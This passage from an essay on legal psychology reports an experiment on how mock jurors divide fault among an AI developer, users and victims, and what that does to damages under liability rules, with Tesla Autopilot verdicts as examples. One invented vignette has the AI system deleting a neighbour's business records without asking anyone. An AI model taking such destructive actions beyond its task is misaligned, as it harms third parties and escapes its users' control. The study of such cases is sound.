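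If blame shifts most when no human agent is visible, the size of the shift should also depend on how visible the company is. The shift should be larger when the program has its own name and the florist has never heard of the company that built it.

Shielding depends on how people see the machine and its developer together, so an experiment has to measure both. It doesn't depend on how many dimensions mind perception has or on all machines being alike. If the dyadic account is right, a developer should avoid the most blame when its program seems to know what it is doing and the developer seems warm and human. No study has tested that combination, and the effect could disappear if people learned that the developer had chosen to present its program that way.

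## What jurors do with the blame they place on an AI system

The verdict form has no line for an AI system, so any fault a juror would have given the system goes to someone else. The company behind the system gains nothing from having its machine blamed if that fault goes to the company, but it may pay less if the fault goes to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this second outcome blame leakage, and their November 2026 experiment measured how often it happens.

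### Four cases, judged three times

The 199 participants were US residents recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They first learned that a party is at fault if it did something a careful party would not have done, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the act made that kind of harm foreseeable. For example, a surgeon who operates with unwashed hands is at fault if the patient dies of an infection. Participants had to pass a quiz on this definition. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 quit before the end.

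Each participant then judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both Z Inc., the company that built and deployed an AI system called GenAIZ, and the system's user.

- In the fake kidnapping, a fan clones an influencer's voice crying for help, once with GenAIZ and otherwise with ordinary software. A scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband, who sends the money without calling her.
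- In the weight-loss case, a man gets a diet plan from GenAIZ for a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores GenAIZ's warning about kidney conditions, fasts and ends up in hospital.
- In the leaked manuscript, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ. Z Inc. trains the system on uploads unless users opt out, so GenAIZ later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
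- In the data loss, a restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix a slow website. The server also holds a neighbour's business records, and most of the data that GenAIZ deletes to free up space is the neighbour's.

The data loss is similar to the florist's case, but the neighbour who lost the data ran the server and had ignored two emails recommending a free backup. The florist had no control over the accounting firm's files, so jurors would have less reason to blame her.

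Participants divided the fault in each case three times. The first time, they could assign some of it to GenAIZ. The researchers then told them that GenAIZ was not a legal person and could not bear fault, so they divided it again among the victim, the user and Z Inc. Before the third division, they learned how liability rules turn percentages into money, and as they typed their percentages, a calculator showed what each defendant would owe. They could see their earlier answers when they made each new division, so forgetting those answers doesn't explain the changes.

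All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which real jurors don't need. Each participant worked alone from a one-paragraph story, whereas jurors hear evidence from both sides and have to agree with one another.

### Who blamed the AI system

When the form listed GenAIZ, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both of their cases gave it some fault in at least one (36%). Participants assigned it fault in about 40% of judgments on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the data loss, but in only 16% on the fake kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan. There was little to blame it for in the last two cases, because the police could not tell whether GenAIZ had made the recording that fooled the husband, and the victim's doctor testified that the diet itself was safe. Participants therefore blamed GenAIZ mainly in the cases where it had done something harmful,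 which were also the cases where Z Inc. bore the most responsibility.

Participants' written explanations show that blaming the system can mean different things. One participant gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on Z Inc., saying it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Bigman and colleagues warned about this reasoning in 2019. Another participant gave GenAIZ 35% but thought it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to", which is close to blaming the company.

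Fault assigned to the AI system was only weakly linked to mind perception. At the end of the survey, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far AI systems can plan and work towards goals and exercise self-control (agency), and how far they can feel pain and pleasure (experience). Fault on the AI system had a correlation of 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience. Both correlations could be zero, and the confidence intervals exclude anything above about 0.26. This counts against the idea that jurors blame an AI system because they tend to see minds in machines.

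It is much weaker evidence against the dyadic account itself, because the questions were about AI systems that participants use in daily life, such as ChatGPT, rather than GenAIZ. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a clever search engine might still have thought that GenAIZ really decided which files to delete. Each scale also had only two questions. The agency questions had a reliability of only 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and unreliable measures make correlations look weaker. The standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.12 to only about 0.15. For experience, 66% of participants answered 0 to both questions, which left little variation to correlate with blame. The experiment also did not vary how much of an agent GenAIZ appeared to be, so it can't show whether a lawyer could increase the blame on a system by describing it differently.

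### Where the blame went

Nguyen and colleagues compared each participant's new percentages with two benchmarks to decide whether blame had leaked. Suppose a participant had originally assigned *d*% to the company and *a*% to the AI system. The absolute benchmark adds the system's whole share to the company's, giving the company (*d* + *a*)%. The proportional benchmark keeps the remaining parties' relative shares the same, giving the company 100*d* / (100 − *a*)%.

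Three participants started with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the author, 40% to Z Inc., 35% to the editor and 15% to GenAIZ. The absolute benchmark for Z Inc. is then 55%, and the proportional benchmark is about 47%. When GenAIZ was no longer on the form, the participants divided the fault in three different ways.

| What the participant did | Author (victim) | Z Inc. | Editor (user) |
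|---|---|---|---|
| Gave GenAIZ's share to Z Inc. | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Raised the author and editor, cut Z Inc. | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The participant who scaled up everyone's share wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". By the absolute benchmark, eight points leaked in that answer, two to the author and six to the editor. The participant in the bottom row moved 25 points to the author and editor, more than GenAIZ had been assigned, and Z Inc. ended up with less fault than it had when GenAIZ was also assigned some.

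Participants had blamed GenAIZ in 97 judgments. By the absolute benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the proportional benchmark, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in three. The proportional count leaves out two judgments in which participants had given GenAIZ all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale. The researchers ignored deviations of up to one percentage point or a tenth of GenAIZ's original share, whichever was larger.

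The 73% depends on the view that Z Inc. ought to pay for GenAIZ's fault, much as an employer answers for a clerk's. The researchers use this view as a reference point without fully endorsing it. A participant who raises everyone's share in proportion has not changed their mind about anyone's relative fault. The 27% is better evidence that removing GenAIZ made people harder on the user or the victim. Even that figure may include some noise, since people often change their numbers a little when they fill in a form again, and no comparison group repeated the task with GenAIZ still on the form. In the other 69 judgments, the company received at least roughly its proportional share.

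Leakage also differs somewhat from shielding. The experiment shows how people reassign a machine's fault when told to, but not how much fault the company would have received if nobody had thought of blaming the machine. All the participants had already had the chance to blame GenAIZ, and some may have felt bound by the numbers they had entered. Measuring shielding would have required another group who started with the shorter form, as real jurors do, and a version of each story in which the program seemed less like an agent.

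The shift of blame to victims fits older research on juries. In *Business on Trial* (2000), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, Valerie Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. Hans found no support for the simple idea that jurors make companies pay because the companies are rich.

### What a leak costs the victim

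The three participants' answers would have led to very different results for the author. Suppose the editor has no money, and the law reduces the author's $100,000 by the author's own share of fault. The table shows what the author would recover from Z Inc. under three rules for dividing liability between defendants. Under the compromise in the last column, which Texas uses, only a defendant that bears most of the fault is also liable for the other's share.

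| Author / Z Inc. / editor | Each pays its own share | Joint and several liability | Joint and several from 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under the first rule, each point of blame that moves from Z Inc. to either the author or the penniless editor costs the author $1,000. Under joint and several liability, only the points that move to the author reduce what the author recovers. If the editor could pay, the author would recover the amounts in the middle column under all three rules.

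Because of the threshold in the last column, even a change that looks harmless can cost the author a lot of money. The participant who scaled everyone up in proportion thought no better of Z Inc. than before, but the author's share of the fault rose from 47%, which is below the threshold, to 55%, which is above it, so the author would lose $43,000. In a state that still bars any victim who is partly at fault, the author would get nothing in all three cases.

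### The human nearest the machine

Leakage to users resembles what Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues see leakage as a related idea.

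Elish's idea only partly fits these results. By the absolute benchmark, blame shifted to users in 48 of the 97 judgments, but it also shifted to victims in 40, and a victim who never used the system is not its operator. The users also had some control over what happened. The editor chose to upload someone else's novel without permission, so some participants may have thought, on reflection, that the editor deserved more of the blame. Elish's idea applies better to someone whose job is to watch a machine and step in when it fails, like a driver using Autopilot.

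In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to make such cars safe, and suggested that national laws might have to set the standards instead.

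This was a judgment about the machine, and a juror who blamed the car lightly could still blame its manufacturer heavily. The leniency is not universal, either. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), in which Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested.

Blame can also shrink without passing to anyone. In later research on sex discrimination in hiring, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to see the company as legally liable. They attributed this to people's belief that an algorithm is not prejudiced. That belief could benefit a company even if people didn't blame the algorithm or anyone else more. The company would benefit because people see less of a mind in its machine,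 as in Srinivasan and Abi's research on brands, and not because they see the machine as an agent.

### Do duties predict the percentages?

The mock-juror experiment also tested the path model. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes or no to whether each person or company had caused the harm, had intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to rank the parties. Parties judged not to have caused the harm ranked lowest, and those judged to have caused it on purpose ranked highest. Parties judged to have caused it by accident fell in between, with a higher rank for each yes to the two questions about prevention. If the model is right, a party with a higher rank should get at least as much fault as one with a lower rank, and parties with the same rank should get similar amounts.

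The ranking predicted fault well. Once GenAIZ was off the form, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons between parties who had caused the harm unintentionally, compared with 58% if each participant's percentages had been shuffled at random. The prediction about equal ranks did poorly, as parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. This does little damage to the path model, because yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a slight duty from a grave one, a difference jurors presumably consider.

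The study design somewhat favored the model. Participants had just learned to look for carelessness, causation and foreseeability, and a one-line hint beside each question more or less gave them the answer. In the data-loss case, for example, the hint was that Z Inc. could easily have made GenAIZ ask before deleting files. The hints don't fully explain the results, because participants' own answers predicted their percentages better than other people's answers about the same cases did.

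The more important gap for shielding is that the ranking left out GenAIZ. The results support the path model's claim that people compare a company with a user by what each should and could have done, but they don't test the model's claim that the company's fault stays the same when its machine seems to have more of a mind.

### When jurors know what the percentages will do

In the last round, some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that bars a victim who is 50% at fault from recovering anything. Others learned only rules without thresholds. The researchers expected people who sympathised with the victim to adjust the percentages of fault they assigned so that the victim would be paid.

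Of 258 judgments by people who had learned a rule with a threshold, only 10 crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, where people had not heard about the thresholds, three of 131 judgments crossed one. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of judgments on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

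One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised Z Inc.'s fault from 10% to 51%, the lowest figure that would make it liable for the editor's share too. This participant now assumed that Z Inc. had led the editor to believe the manuscript was safe, which was not in the story. None of those who crossed a threshold and gave reasons mentioned the rule or the money. This is consistent with Alicke's view that people first decide whom they want to blame and then interpret the facts to suit, but seven written explanations are too few to establish it.

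Real juries may respond more strongly. Best and Donohue (2012), whose study Nguyen and colleagues describe, found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states where this would bar recovery than in states where it would not. States differ in other ways, so the rule may not be the cause. But the experiment had limited power to detect such behaviour, because participants had already committed to a figure and many were far from a threshold. For the rule that bars recovery by a victim with any fault, only 23% of judgments fell in the range where the researchers thought a change likely.

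### Making the company cover the user's share

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI in states where each defendant normally pays only its own share. Joint and several liability would apply if two or more parties carelessly deployed or used such a system and together caused a harm that a court can't divide. Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit defendants to their own share, already make exceptions for certain kinds of pollution.

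The exception would undo much of the harm from leakage to users, who usually have less money than the company. In the bottom row of the author's table, it would raise the victim's recovery from $30,000 to $75,000. It would not help when blame leaks to the victim, because the law would still deduct the victim's share. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame leaked only to the victim.

The researchers concede that the rule could burden small and medium-sized AI firms and slow their innovation. They think stronger incentives to prevent harm and buy insurance would justify these drawbacks. A small developer with 10% of the fault, for example, might owe almost the whole loss if the user had no money. The rule also applies to users, so it could hurt them too. If Z Inc. were a bankrupt start-up, the editor with 35% of the fault would owe the author $90,000. In the florist's case, the accounting firm could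 end up paying for the developer's carelessness.

Another objection is that jurors might find a blameless company 1% at fault so that the victim could collect everything from it. The researchers think this unlikely because learning about joint and several liability raised findings of company fault by only 0.6 percentage points. But the confidence interval runs from −6.4 to 7.5 points, so the true effect could be large enough to matter to companies. Real jurors might also feel more sympathy for an injured person in the courtroom than participants felt for an author they read about in a paragraph.

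### What juries have decided

In the Key Largo case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury found compensatory damages of $129 million. McGee, who was not a defendant, will not pay his 67% share, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's third came to about $42.5 million, as the BBC's *Tesla found partly to blame for fatal Autopilot crash* reported. The remaining $86 million or so is an example of what victims can lose when jurors assign fault to someone other than the company, though the McGee settlement presumably covered some of it.

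The jurors were generous to the victims and angry enough with Tesla to punish it, yet they still found the driver twice as much at fault. Tesla complained in its motion that they had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when the plaintiffs asked for $54 million, and blamed this on prejudicial evidence, including statements by Elon Musk. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

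The division of blame may affect punitive damages as well as compensation. Tesla also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant itself has to pay. If a court accepted that, each percentage point of blame that moved from Tesla to McGee would save the company about $1.3 million in compensation and $3.9 million in punitive damages.

Tesla defended Autopilot and blamed the driver, which worked "to some extent", according to Marquette Law School. A company has good reason to defend its system rather than blame it, because in a product defect case, the more its lawyer blames the machine, the more the lawyer seems to admit the defect.

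Lawyers for injured people can therefore be the ones who blame the machine. In a 2023 trial in Riverside, California, over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs' lawyer told jurors that "Autopilot went crazy" and immediately called this a manufacturing defect. Tesla's lawyer replied that someone in the car must have turned the steering wheel (Fortune, 2023). The jury sided with Tesla. Earlier that year, a Los Angeles jury had also found Tesla not at fault in a case brought by Justine Hsu, who said that Autopilot had steered her car into a median (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla’s Autopilot caused a crash*).

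After the Riverside verdict, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Stempel that juries were still focused on "a human in the driver's seat being where the buck stops". The two verdicts are weak evidence of a moral crumple zone, although his description sounds much like one. The Riverside jurors had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. They could have thought Autopilot was badly designed, or Tesla's advertising reckless, and still have answered no. A jury that finds the company not at fault also has no reason to assign it a percentage of the blame.

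A human employee's blame, by contrast, can appear on the verdict form. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, jurors gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, and because the total of 64% was above the state's 60% threshold, the employer became liable for the other defendants' shares too. If the employee had been a program, the form would have had no line for its 19%. If the jurors had then scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, the employer would have had about 56%, below the threshold.

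Lawsuits over chatbots could put such questions to many more juries. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, including 30 new ones over its alleged role in the school massacre at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Where the user is also the victim, as in the Wan case, any blame that shifts to that person reduces the compensation. In a case about a massacre, jurors would have to compare a company's carelessness with a killer's intentions, and they might assign the company a small share of the fault even if they thought its conduct disgraceful. Some cases will end in settlements, which don't show how a jury would have divided the fault. Character.AI, another chatbot company, had settled by June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its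 Big Tobacco moment*.

### What a form without the machine can hide

A verdict shows whether jurors found a company at fault, how much of the fault they gave it relative to the other parties on the form, and what it has to pay. The *Special Verdict Form* in the Huang case against Tesla separates the first two questions. Jurors first decide whether each party was at fault, then fill in the percentages, entering 0 for any party they cleared. A juror who thinks the software alone is to blame could therefore clear the company before assigning any percentages.

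A verdict can't show how much the jurors blamed the machine or what they did with that blame. Jurors with very different opinions could have reached the 67% and 33% split in the Key Largo case. The figures on the left of this table are invented.

| What jurors think (McGee / Tesla / Autopilot) | What they do with Autopilot's share | Verdict (McGee / Tesla) |
|---|---|---|
| 67 / 33 / 0 | Nothing to move | 67 / 33 |
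| 67 / 8 / 25 | Give it all to Tesla | 67 / 33 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | Scale up both in proportion | 67 / 33 |
| 42 / 33 / 25 | Give it all to McGee | 67 / 33 |

In the bottom row, the jurors think Tesla and its software were together 58% at fault, but Tesla pays for only 33%, a difference of about $32 million of the $129 million. In the second row, Tesla pays for everything the jurors blamed on Autopilot. Nobody could tell from the verdicts which jury was which.

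Asking jurors afterwards why they chose a number would help, but some participants crossed a threshold without mentioning it, which suggests that people do not always report their reasons. It would be more reliable to give mock juries the same trial evidence and randomly vary whether the form has a line for the AI system and whether the AI system or a human employee made the same mistake. If the company's share were lower with the AI system than with the employee, after adding the employee's share to the employer's as the Pennsylvania court did, the company would be paying less because the form has no line for the AI system.
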